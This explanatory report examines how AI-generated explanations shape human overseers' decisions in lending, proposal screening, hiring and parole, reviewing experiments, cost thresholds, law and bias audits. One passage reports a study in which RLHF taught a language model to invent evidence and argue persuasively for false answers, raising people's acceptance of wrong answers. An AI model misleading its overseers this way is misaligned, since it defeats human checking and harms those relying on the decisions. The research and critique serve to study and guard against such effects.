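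People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar but weaker effect that was not quite statistically significant. The effect seemed to fade with extreme persuasion, perhaps because people found the wording unconvincing.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, so the additional agreement brought no overall benefit. The researchers also found no evidence that explanations changed how closely people's confidence matched their accuracy (calibration). People took longest to decide after reading the extremely persuasive text, although timing began only once the whole text had appeared.

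About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw only its prediction. The share was 31% with neutral explanations, 22.5% with mildly persuasive ones, and 23.8% with extremely persuasive ones. The lower shares with persuasive explanations could be due to chance. The extremely persuasive explanations also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of persuasiveness.

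An argument for an answer can make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), seeing a rationale for an answer led people to rate it as more plausible if it was wrong and less plausible if it was right. One possible reason is that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious.

Models can learn to write persuasive explanations even when no one asks for them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long passages, using a reward that imitated human judgments of whether an answer and its supporting argument were correct. The model's accuracy barely changed, but when it was wrong, people with three minutes to check the answer accepted it 65.1% of the time, compared with 41.0% before training. The model had learned to select or invent supporting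 evidence and to write consistent arguments for false answers.

### Telling better decisions from compliance

The same software can produce helpful rationales or merely persuasive ones because its purpose enters only through the target. In Shu and colleagues' general formula, the value of a rationale *e* for a case *x* with the right answer *y* is

V(x, e, y) = Σ S(a | x, e) × U(a, y),

where *a* is now the person's decision, the sum runs over all possible decisions, S is the simulator's probability for each one, and U is its value. HD-RL sets U to 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and then trains on the logarithm of V. A bank could enter its gains and losses in euros instead, so that approving a bad loan counts more than refusing a good one. A lender that only wanted officers to approve its refusals could set U to 1 for every agreement. The simulator and the training would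 stay the same.

The bank can detect compliance by using files with known answers to measure how often officers agree with the classifier and how often they correct its errors. If a new style of rationale leads officers to agree more often but correct a smaller share of errors, it has made them more compliant.

The bank could also run the training with the right answers reversed and test the resulting rationales on volunteers using old files. If these rationales led people to wrong decisions as easily as the normal ones led them to right decisions, the method would work mainly by steering people. Li and Yin's experiments suggest this is a real possibility.

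If a rationale doesn't state a verdict, the bank could show it to people without the file and ask them to guess which decision it favours. If they usually guess correctly, the rationale contains a hidden recommendation. The bank should then compare the rationale with the recommendation alone, to see whether the rest of the text adds anything.

People may also learn something from a useful rationale that applies to other cases. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* proposes measuring whether a rationale helps a person answer similar new questions. For example, an officer who learns from a rationale that a former bank's error can explain missed payments may check for such an error in the next file. The officer would learn nothing reusable from a rationale that only calls refusal prudent.

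All of these tests measure what a rationale does to decisions, so the bank still needs separate tests of faithfulness.

Asking officers whether they find the rationales helpful is not enough, because Li and Yin's participants did not notice that the influences were false. Experience may not correct this either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with AI advisers that were either always right or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable advisers later persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable ones 21%. Without this feedback, the unreliable advisers persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable ones 38%.

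Loan officers rarely get such prompt feedback. The bank also lacks many of the correct answers that the training and most of these tests require, because it can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid. It could ask a panel of experienced officers to decide a sample of old files with all the documents and plenty of time, but collecting thousands of such decisions would be expensive. Agreement is much simpler to measure because the software records each acceptance, so a bank could easily end up training the system to get officers to accept its recommendations without having chosen that goal.

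## How does the right content depend on the type of decision?

The loan classifier predicts whether an applicant will repay, which nobody at the bank can check when deciding on the loan. But someone reviewing an automatic answer to "When did the tenant sign this contract?" can check it in the contract right away. An explanation that helps this reviewer may not help the loan officer, which could be one reason why experiments on explanations so often seem to contradict each other.

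### Answers an overseer can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify whether the recommendation is correct. In its main example, an AI reports whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit. A person who sees only "yes" must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its route, the person can follow it to check whether it crosses a wall.

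Suppose an AI draws a route through each of 100 solvable mazes, and 70 of the routes are valid. A person working alone solves 80% of mazes. If this person checks every route, accepts the valid ones and solves the other 30 mazes unaided, the pair gets 70 + 24 = 94 correct routes. The pair shows complementary performance, which means it does better than either member alone, even though the AI is worse at mazes than the person.

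Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions may take extremely long to find but little time to check. One example is whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may require a huge search, but anyone can check a proposed one by looking at each link once.

They also sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. It did in five, which covered mazes, trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions where the explanation was interactive. All five showed complementary performance, meaning that people with the AI's help beat both the AI and their own unaided performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's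 recommendation and confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

Most of the 21 failures involved feature influences, for tasks such as predicting income or reoffending. Fok and Weld think these explanations tend to go wrong in two ways. If the influences match what the overseer expects, they reassure the overseer whether or not the recommendation is right. If they don't match, the overseer often explains the difference away. At best, the influences reveal such an obvious misuse of a feature that the overseer disregards the recommendation.

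On this view, whether an explanation is faithful hardly matters for the decision. A route through a maze is just as useful if the AI found it by a different method from the one the AI describes. Fok and Weld limit this claim to decisions about single cases, and accept that developers may need faithful explanations to find faults in a system.

The theory has some weak points. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification in experiments whose results were already published, so the neat division may partly reflect hindsight. They also describe verification as a matter of degree that depends on the person, the task and the explanation. That is realistic, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any failure can be attributed to an explanation that didn't make checking easy enough.

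Even when people can check an AI's answer, checking has to take little effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading comprehension experiment in which people could check the AI by reading the passage themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Both took about the same effort, and people tended to accept the AI's answer without doing either. Helena Vasconcelos, who worked on the maze experiments, concludes that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

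Another difficulty for the theory is that people sometimes benefit from information that can't verify an answer. In a small study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, participants judging what another person earned were helped by similar examples, which were evidence of the person's income but not proof. This is mainly a reason to doubt the strict version of the theory.

Dividing the recommendation into claims helps identify which ones the loan officer can check against the file. The officer can verify that the applicant missed two payments (page 3) and that the former bank caused this (page 8), but no document can verify that the risk is 31%. The bank can test that figure only across many files, by checking whether about 31 in 100 approved applicants with this score defaulted. The display should therefore help the officer check the inputs, and the analysts should be responsible for the risk estimate.

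### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments with university students in science and engineering. Two used Raven-style matrices, visual puzzles in which the solver picks the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. The third used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Both kinds of problem have one correct answer that a person can in principle prove.

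In the first experiment, 27 students answered each visual puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer after each of these last two steps. The explanation was either a few written sentences or a heat map made by occlusion.

| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
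| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. On puzzles where the AI was wrong, 33.67% of answers were correct both before and after the explanation. The students' confidence in their own answers also influenced whether they followed the AI. When they initially disagreed with it, they changed 81.8% of their least confident answers to the AI's, compared with 35.9% of their most confident ones.

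The second experiment compared types of support directly, with 100 students in five groups of 20. Each student solved ten hard puzzles, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Students without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Written explanations, heat maps and probabilities for each option were not significantly better than the prediction alone.

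Students with written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's mistakes (13 of 80), while students who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5% (30 of 80). The test across all four groups gave p = .055, which means that if the type of support made no difference, results at least this uneven would still occur about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual limit of 5%. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and it could also have produced this one by chance.

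Another problem with the comparison is that the written explanations came with predictions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, while the probabilities came with predictions from DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles. One model's errors may simply have been easier to notice. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the paper's first version was titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance. The August 2026 revision dropped the word "persuasion" and concluded that no single type of support works everywhere.

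Students with probabilities also did no better overall than the 60% they would have scored by accepting every prediction. Cohen and colleagues calculated that the same answers would have scored 69.5% under a simple rule that accepts the AI's answer when its top option is far more probable than its second, and otherwise keeps the student's. They worked out the rule after the experiment, so it still needs to be tested on new people.

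The third experiment produced a very different result. In four groups of 20, 80 students each answered ten questions, and the AI was again right on six. ChatGPT-5 supplied the predictions, probabilities and one set of explanations. Experts had written another set for an earlier study.

| Shown with the prediction | Accuracy | Agreement rate | Error recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
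| Explanation by the model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Explanation by experts | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who saw the model's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and they were the only ones to exceed the AI's 60% accuracy. They accepted more of its correct answers and corrected more of its mistakes. The evidence that they corrected more mistakes is less certain than the evidence that they accepted more correct answers, because the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery from the AI's mistakes, which may be a copying error. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether the students would have done just as well alone.

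This result fits poorly with Fok and Weld's account, which classed an earlier experiment with logic questions among those where explanations did not allow verification. They could answer that ChatGPT-5's explanations set out the argument more clearly, which made checking possible. That would fit the high recovery rate, since a reader who sees each step can find the one that fails. But it would also mean that nobody can tell from the task alone whether an explanation will be verifiable.

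Cohen and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped with logic questions because both consist of language, whereas the reader has to turn a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes and positions. This is plausible, but the experiments also used different models. When the researchers prepared explanations for the first experiment, Claude sometimes had trouble counting the shapes, and they had to give it the numbers. The probabilities differed too. For the puzzles, they were often spread over several options, but when ChatGPT-5 got a logic question wrong, it frequently gave its answer a probability close to 1, so the overseer could not tell from the probabilities that the answer might be wrong.

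Words alone don't explain the success either, since they did not improve accuracy in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. Participants there made forecasts from a few facts about a person, and they could not settle the answer by finding a flaw in the argument. A written argument therefore seems most promising when the recommendation rests on an argument, such as one about whether an applicant's contract meets a clause in the bank's rules. It seems less likely to improve an officer's judgment of a 31% risk.

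### Recommendations to pass and to reject

Most experiments report one figure for all recommendations, but overseers may treat a "no" differently from a "yes". Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), using 48 of the 531 proposals submitted to MIT Solve's 2024 challenge on health equity. MIT Solve is a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds projects with a social purpose. The 228 screeners were 72 experts connected with the programme and 156 students or recent graduates.

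The screeners had to decide whether to send each proposal to outside reviewers, and they had two and a half minutes per proposal, measured by a timer. A proposal had to meet five criteria. Three were fairly objective: it had reached the prototype stage, it addressed the challenge, and it relied on technology. The two subjective criteria were whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time.

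The language model GPT-4 judged every proposal on each criterion and recommended passing 20 of the 48. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, and the recommendation with a written rationale. The table shows how often the screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendations. In the first column, the screeners could not see the recommendations, so the figures show how often they would have agreed anyway.

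| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation alone | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | about 56% |

The rationale made a difference only in the last row, where it added about 12 percentage points. The recommendations in that row were the ones screeners would least often have reached themselves and could least easily check against the file. Experts responded to the rationales for rejection much as the others did, so experience with such proposals did not visibly reduce the effect.

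Mouse-click records show that when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on an objective criterion and gave a rationale, screeners who clicked around the application more were more likely to pass it anyway. If the rationale is that there is no prototype, for example, a screener who searches the application may find one. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a subjective criterion without giving a rationale, screeners who clicked more were more likely to agree with the rejection. Lane and colleagues suspect that a rationale replaced this search because it already supplied a reason. But the screeners chose how much to click, so these patterns don't show that searching the application caused their decisions.

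More agreement with GPT-4 would be welcome if GPT-4 had been right. Checking that requires a benchmark, and the accounts of the study differ somewhat. In the early version, outside judges gave higher ratings to proposals chosen by screeners who saw only the recommendation than to those chosen by screeners who saw a rationale or had no AI help. A conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), draws on 3,002 decisions and finds that screeners did better with either kind of AI help than with none, but that the rationale brought no further gain.

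A later version measured mistakes against the verdicts of an expert panel. A false positive was a proposal that the screener passed but the panel would have rejected, and a false negative was one that the screener rejected but the panel would have advanced. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes this version as finding that rationales led screeners to disproportionately follow recommendations to reject, "substantially increasing false negatives". *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, Okoone's business summary of the same research, reports that false positives fell. Neither account gives the rates, so it is unclear how large either change was.

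Anything that makes screeners reject more proposals will tend to reduce false positives and increase false negatives, so the direction of the effect is not very surprising. The rationales' weakness is that they increased agreement without improving decisions overall. The panel's verdict is also only an informed opinion, since nobody knows what the rejected projects would have achieved.

### What each mistake costs

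A change that prevents some false positives and adds some false negatives may be good or bad, depending on what each costs. Call a case bad if the organisation should reject it. If passing a bad case costs B, rejecting a good one costs G, and q is the probability that the case is bad, then rejection is the cheaper choice when qB is greater than (1 − q)G, which means when

q > G / (G + B).

The table applies this to the loan and to a hypothetical first round of proposal screening. In the screening, passing a weak proposal wastes 100 euros of a reviewer's time, and rejecting a strong one loses the funder a project worth 900 euros. The middle row adds 2,000 euros for the harm to an applicant who would have repaid the loan but doesn't get it.

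| Decision | Cost of passing a bad case (B) | Cost of rejecting a good case (G) | Reject if the probability of a bad case exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan, counting the bank's money only | 4,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Loan, also counting harm to the applicant | 4,000 | 3,000 | 43% |
| First round of screening | 100 | 900 | 90% |

An applicant with a 31% risk fails the bank's own test but passes the one that includes the applicant's interests. The score is the same under both tests, so explaining the score can't reveal the disagreement. The officer needs to see the threshold and which interests were used to set it.

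Suppose that adding rationales to 100 cases has the effect reported from the MIT experiment. Reviewers reject six bad cases that they would have passed, but also four good ones, so they make two fewer mistakes in total. The bank saves 24,000 euros and loses 4,000, for a net gain of 20,000. The funder saves 600 euros and loses 3,600, for a net loss of 3,000, even though its reviewers became more accurate.

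The thresholds also determine how strong the evidence must be. To reject a proposal in the first round, the funder should be at least 90% sure that it is weak. A general comment about quality can hardly justify that much certainty, but if the rules require a prototype, the applicants' own statement that they have not yet built anything might. A recommendation to pass needs much less support, because an outside reviewer will examine the proposal next. The bank officer, by contrast, needs good evidence for an approval, such as the new contract, because the bank, counting only its own money, should lend only if repayment is at least 80% likely.

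The right content can also depend on the rules of the decision. At MIT Solve, a proposal must meet all five criteria to pass, so one failed criterion is enough to prove that a rejection is right. A recommendation to reject can point to that failure, but to check a recommendation to pass, the screener has to go through all five criteria. The reverse is true of a maze, where one valid route proves that the maze can be solved, but a faulty route doesn't prove that it can't, because there may be another way through.

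Mistaken rejections also tend to stay hidden. The funder discovers a weak proposal when the next reviewer reads it but, like the bank, seldom learns what became of the good cases it turned away. This is a reason to show the best evidence for passing a case next to every recommendation to reject it, even where a mistaken pass would do more harm than a mistaken rejection. According to Okoone, the researchers suggest testing displays that give reasons on both sides. They also expect that one-sided rationales could suit work such as fraud detection, where an organisation may want its staff to be suspicious.

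Some organisations use the score to decide which cases a person sees. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes the tool the programme later used, which sorted applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review" and required a staff member to decide only the last group. With costs like those in the table, a funder would want to keep the "Fail" group small and limit it to cases with a clear defect, because a person might never see a good proposal placed there.

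### Reasons owed to the person affected

The loan officer and the applicant both want to find out whether the refusal is wrong, but the applicant may also need to know what to change before applying again and whom to ask for a review. Laws in several places entitle applicants to some of this information, but they don't always require the content that would help an overseer.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because the agency's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk.

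The Court held that she could demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent changes in her personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the agency believes that an answer would expose trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests.

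The bank cannot avoid this right simply by having an officer sign each refusal. In an earlier ruling, from December 2023, the Court decided that when the German credit agency SCHUFA produces a credit score, that counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. If the officer accepts almost every recommendation, the signatures are little evidence that the bank bases its decisions on anything else.

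Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability*) of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already grant this right.

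For the loan, the bank would have to tell the applicant that software estimated the risk of default, that an officer made the final decision, and what that decision was mainly based on. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems, so a lender should not assume that it also starts to apply in December 2027.

American law is more specific about how to pick the reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. Saying only that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or required score is not enough. The official commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered.

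The commentary accepts two ways of choosing these factors in a points-based scoring system. The lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those who only just passed. In either case it names the factors with the largest shortfalls. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. Suppose the pass mark is 60 points and an applicant gets 30:

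| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 10 | 30 | 20 | 18 | 8 |
| Share of income going to debts | 15 | 28 | 13 | 30 | 15 |
| Time in current job | 5 | 12 | 7 | 15 | 10 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects the payment record and the debts, and the second selects the debts and the time in the job. As before, the result depends on the choice of baseline, which here has legal consequences. The second method is more useful to someone who wants to apply again because it compares them with people who barely succeeded, while the first compares them with the average applicant, who may be well above the pass mark.

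American lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. They can give "length of employment" as a reason without saying that eight months was too short or that two years would have been enough. An applicant in the EU could expect a fuller explanation after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. The overseer needs more still, because neither notice would necessarily direct anyone to the former bank's letter.

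The most detailed list of possible contents comes from the United Kingdom. In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection there, and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. This guidance distinguishes six types of explanation, which the loan can illustrate:

- Rationale: the reasons for the decision, such as the missed payments and the debts.
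- Responsibility: who developed and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review.
- Data: which data the bank used, and where it came from.
- Fairness: what the bank did to prevent biased or discriminatory decisions.
- Safety and performance: how accurate and reliable the classifier is.
- Impact: how the bank considered the effects of its decisions on people.

Which of these to put first depends on five factors: the domain, the impact on the person, the kind of data, the urgency and the audience. A refused borrower can act on a debt ratio, so the reasons and the data matter most. A patient whose scan shows a bleed cannot change the scan and has no time to read, and may mainly want to know that the system is reliable and that a doctor has looked at the result. The guidance is not itself law. Parliament changed the underlying rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits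 fully automated decisions in more cases but still requires organisations to inform the people concerned and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention.

It would be safer for a bank to generate the refusal notice after the officer has decided, and base it on the officer's actual reasons, than to use one text for both the officer and the applicant. A refusal letter that is ready to send before the decision gives the officer a complete justification for one of the two outcomes, much like the rationales in the MIT experiment. And if the officer refuses because of the debts and disregards the missed payments, a notice copied from the classifier's influences would give the applicant a false reason.

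### Matching content to the decision

The table gives a starting point for each type of decision and marks where the content rests on experiments.

| Type of decision | What to show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer can check the answer quickly | The route, passage or calculation that proves it | Experiments, in Fok and Weld's review |
| Forecast about a person | The inputs with their sources, relevant facts the classifier lacked, and similar past cases | Argument; a small exploratory experiment supports similar cases |
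| Visual puzzle | The prediction, possibly with probabilities | Experiment by Cohen and colleagues, with no significant gain from any addition |
| Written logic question | The prediction with a step-by-step argument | Experiment by Cohen and colleagues, with 20 people per group |
| Rejection on an objective criterion | The criterion and the passage that fails it | Argument; in the experiment by Lane and colleagues, a rationale did not change how often screeners agreed |
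| Rejection on a subjective criterion | The recommendation without a one-sided rationale, and the best evidence for passing | Experiment by Lane and colleagues for leaving out the rationale; argument for adding the evidence |
| One mistake costs much more than the other | The threshold, the costs behind it, and the evidence against the costlier mistake | Calculation |
| The person affected is entitled to reasons | The main reasons actually used, the role of the software, and how to obtain a review | Law and official guidance |

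## What should be shown when the decision may be unfair?

A notice can accurately give the main reasons for one refusal without revealing whether the system treats women worse than men. Recruitment is one example. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes software that extracts data from CVs and job descriptions, scores how well they match, and ranks applicants to produce a shortlist for a recruiter. The AI Act classes such software as high-risk, like credit scoring.

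Protected features are characteristics, such as sex and race, that the law forbids employers to discriminate on. An employer can leave them out of a classifier, but the classifier may still use proxies, which are other features correlated with them.

### A proxy in a hiring classifier

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for jobs with an employer. Its classifier gives everyone 50 points, adds 20 for the required qualification, subtracts 15 for a career break in the past five years, and shortlists anyone with at least 60. It isn't given the applicant's sex. In each group, 60 people have the qualification, and career breaks are equally common among those with and without it. However, 40% of the women have had a break in that period, compared with 10% of the men. Assume that a break is unrelated to how well someone does the job.

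A qualified woman with a career break gets 55 points, so the classifier rejects her. The average applicant gets 58.25. Her marginal Shapley values are +8 for the qualification, −11.25 for the break and 0 for her sex. A man with the same history would get the same score and the same values.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 60 |
| Qualified applicants with a career break | 24 | 6 |
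| Shortlisted | 36 | 54 |
| Share of qualified applicants rejected | 40% | 10% |
| Influence of sex on each score | 0 | 0 |

The women's selection rate is 67% of the men's. Under the "four-fifths rule", a common American guideline, a ratio below 80% is evidence of adverse impact. If the women had taken breaks as rarely as the men, the classifier would have rejected 6 qualified women instead of 24. The other 18 rejections come from the difference in how often the two groups took breaks, but nobody can identify those 18 women, because all 24 have the same features and score.

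A recruiter could also easily miss the pattern when comparing a few files. In random batches of 10 women and 10 men, the classifier would shortlist at least as many women as men more than a quarter of the time. Conditional Shapley values would attribute some influence to sex, but calculating them requires a record of each applicant's sex.

### Noticing bias and correcting it

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice when a model uses a proxy for gender. They asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. One version of the model used the applicant's gender, and the other used the applicant's university, with attendance at a women's college acting as the proxy.

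Showing feature influences helped participants recognise the unfairness when the model used gender, but not when it used the applicant's university. In both cases, it led them to accept fewer women. One participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", apparently taking the model's bias as evidence about the college.

The researchers then told participants that the model had failed the four-fifths rule, and told some of them how strongly each college was associated with women. These warnings made acceptance rates more equal among people who saw feature influences from the model with the proxy. But their decisions were still not significantly fairer than those of people who saw neither the influences nor the warnings, so the warnings may mainly have undone the harm from the influences.

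Professionals also respond weakly to such warnings. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some had help from an AI that favoured men and Germans. Their screen showed how the AI graded gender and nationality, and the researchers warned them that relying on it could lead to discrimination. Others had help from a version that did not use those features.

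Participants followed both versions equally often, in 55% of cases according to Gaudeul and colleagues' conference summary. Choosing randomly between two people would match the AI's recommendation about 50% of the time, so many participants may have paid little attention to either version. The fairer AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

Biased recommendations can also influence people who show no such bias on their own. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés. According to HR Dive, participants without AI chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, but those with a moderately biased AI showed the same preferences as the AI.

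### Gendered and task-relevant words

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, examined which recommendations people override when a display reveals gender bias. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI gave a recommendation for each biography and was right about eight. Its six errors all followed gender stereotypes, mistaking three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

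The researchers trained two classifiers that gave the same 14 recommendations but relied on different words. One relied on task-relevant words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words associated with gender, including pronouns, "husband" and less obvious ones such as "engineering". LIME highlighted the most influential words for two groups of participants, while a third group saw no highlights.

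| | No highlights | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Rating of the AI's fairness (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men in the share of professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Larger | 9.7 points |

Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when it highlighted gendered words than when it highlighted task-relevant ones. The differences in accuracy were not significant, and neither kind of highlighting improved the ratio of overrides that fixed an error to overrides that introduced one.

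The highlights changed how the errors were split between women and men. Without highlights, participants mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the male ones. Participants who were shown gendered words were more likely to change a woman's label from teacher to professor, whether or not she was a professor. They also mistook more male professors for teachers, and these two changes halved the gap. Those who were shown task-relevant words went along with the stereotypes more often, and the gap grew.

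Both classifiers made the same mistakes, yet participants considered the one with task-relevant words much fairer. Their sense of fairness affected how many recommendations they overrode, but not how well they chose which ones to override. Those who rated the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who rated it fairest overrode 31%.

The choice of biographies partly explains the smaller gap. Every AI error matched a stereotype, so people who became more willing to contradict stereotypes were likely to narrow the gap. If a system's errors contradicted stereotypes instead, the same willingness could widen it.

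### Fairness explanations in parole decisions

A fairness explanation describes how a system treats groups instead of how it scored one person. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chart showing the size and direction of the AI's overall bias and how much each feature contributes to it. To calculate a feature's contribution, a program measures the gap between the groups, shuffles that feature's values among all the people, and measures how much the gap shrinks.

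This would expose the proxy in the hiring example. The classifier shortlists 36% of the women and 54% of the men, a gap of 18 percentage points. If a program shuffled the career breaks among the applicants, 25% of each group would have one on average, and the classifier would shortlist 45% of each. The career break therefore accounts for the whole gap, although its influence on an individual score looks the same for women and men.

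Daish and colleagues tested charts about ethnic bias with 48 Americans, who used criminal records to decide whether to grant people parole. The researchers had altered the records so that reoffending was equally common across races and sexes. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and a random number generator produced the charts.

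For each participant, the researchers calculated the difference in accuracy between Black and white candidates and between men and women. They ignored the direction of each difference so that opposite biases would not cancel out. The last row of the table is a calculation for someone who is right about 60% of the time regardless of the candidate's race or sex.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
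|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that people made significantly fairer decisions with the charts than alone. But each condition had twice as many decisions as the one before, and chance differences shrink as that number grows. A calculation that assumes nobody was biased and the charts had no effect predicts roughly the same fall in the gaps. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions, but the calculation suggests that those numbers could explain most of the result.

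The study also reports that the average share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45.3% for people deciding alone to 62.8% with the charts. The first figure is puzzling because half the candidates had reoffended and participants were right about 60% of all candidates, so more than half of all denials must have been correct. The average is probably low because it counts every participant equally, including those who denied parole to very few candidates. Having so few denials is more likely when each participant makes only eight decisions.

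The charts also made the system significantly harder to use. The participants were not experts, and the random charts could not help them identify wrong recommendations. This study provides little evidence that fairness explanations make decisions fairer. A better test would give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition and use charts that describe a real classifier.

### Hiding protected features

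Employers have good reason to hide sex and race from recruiters. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) cite studies in which recruiters preferred otherwise identical applications with male names. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, therefore hides candidates' names, photos and gender from its recruiters.

Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, where Kaya works. Women were 70% as likely as men to be among the AI's top suggestions. They were 81% as likely as men to be contacted when recruiters skipped the suggestions and ran their own searches, and 85% as likely when recruiters reviewed the suggestions before searching. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the AI learned its bias from the period when recruiters could still see names and photos.

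The recruiters chose when to use the AI, so we cannot conclude from these figures that combining the two caused the improvement. The comparison also covers all available CVs, not just those of qualified candidates, so part of the gap could reflect which jobs were vacant. The researchers had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names to measure the gap. An employer that hides protected features from its recruiters should therefore still make them available to its auditors.

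### Comparing an applicant with a matched person

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) proposes scoring each applicant twice, the second time with protected features and known proxies set to values typical of the advantaged group. This is a counterfactual explanation that changes only features that should not affect the decision. The shift is the first score minus the second, and the program flags the case if the decision changes.

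For the qualified woman with a career break, changing only her sex gives a shift of zero. Removing the break as well raises her score from 55 to 70, so the shift is −15 and the program flags her rejection. It would also flag the six qualified men with breaks. Whoever sets up the test must decide whether a comparable man is one with her career history or one with the history that men usually have.

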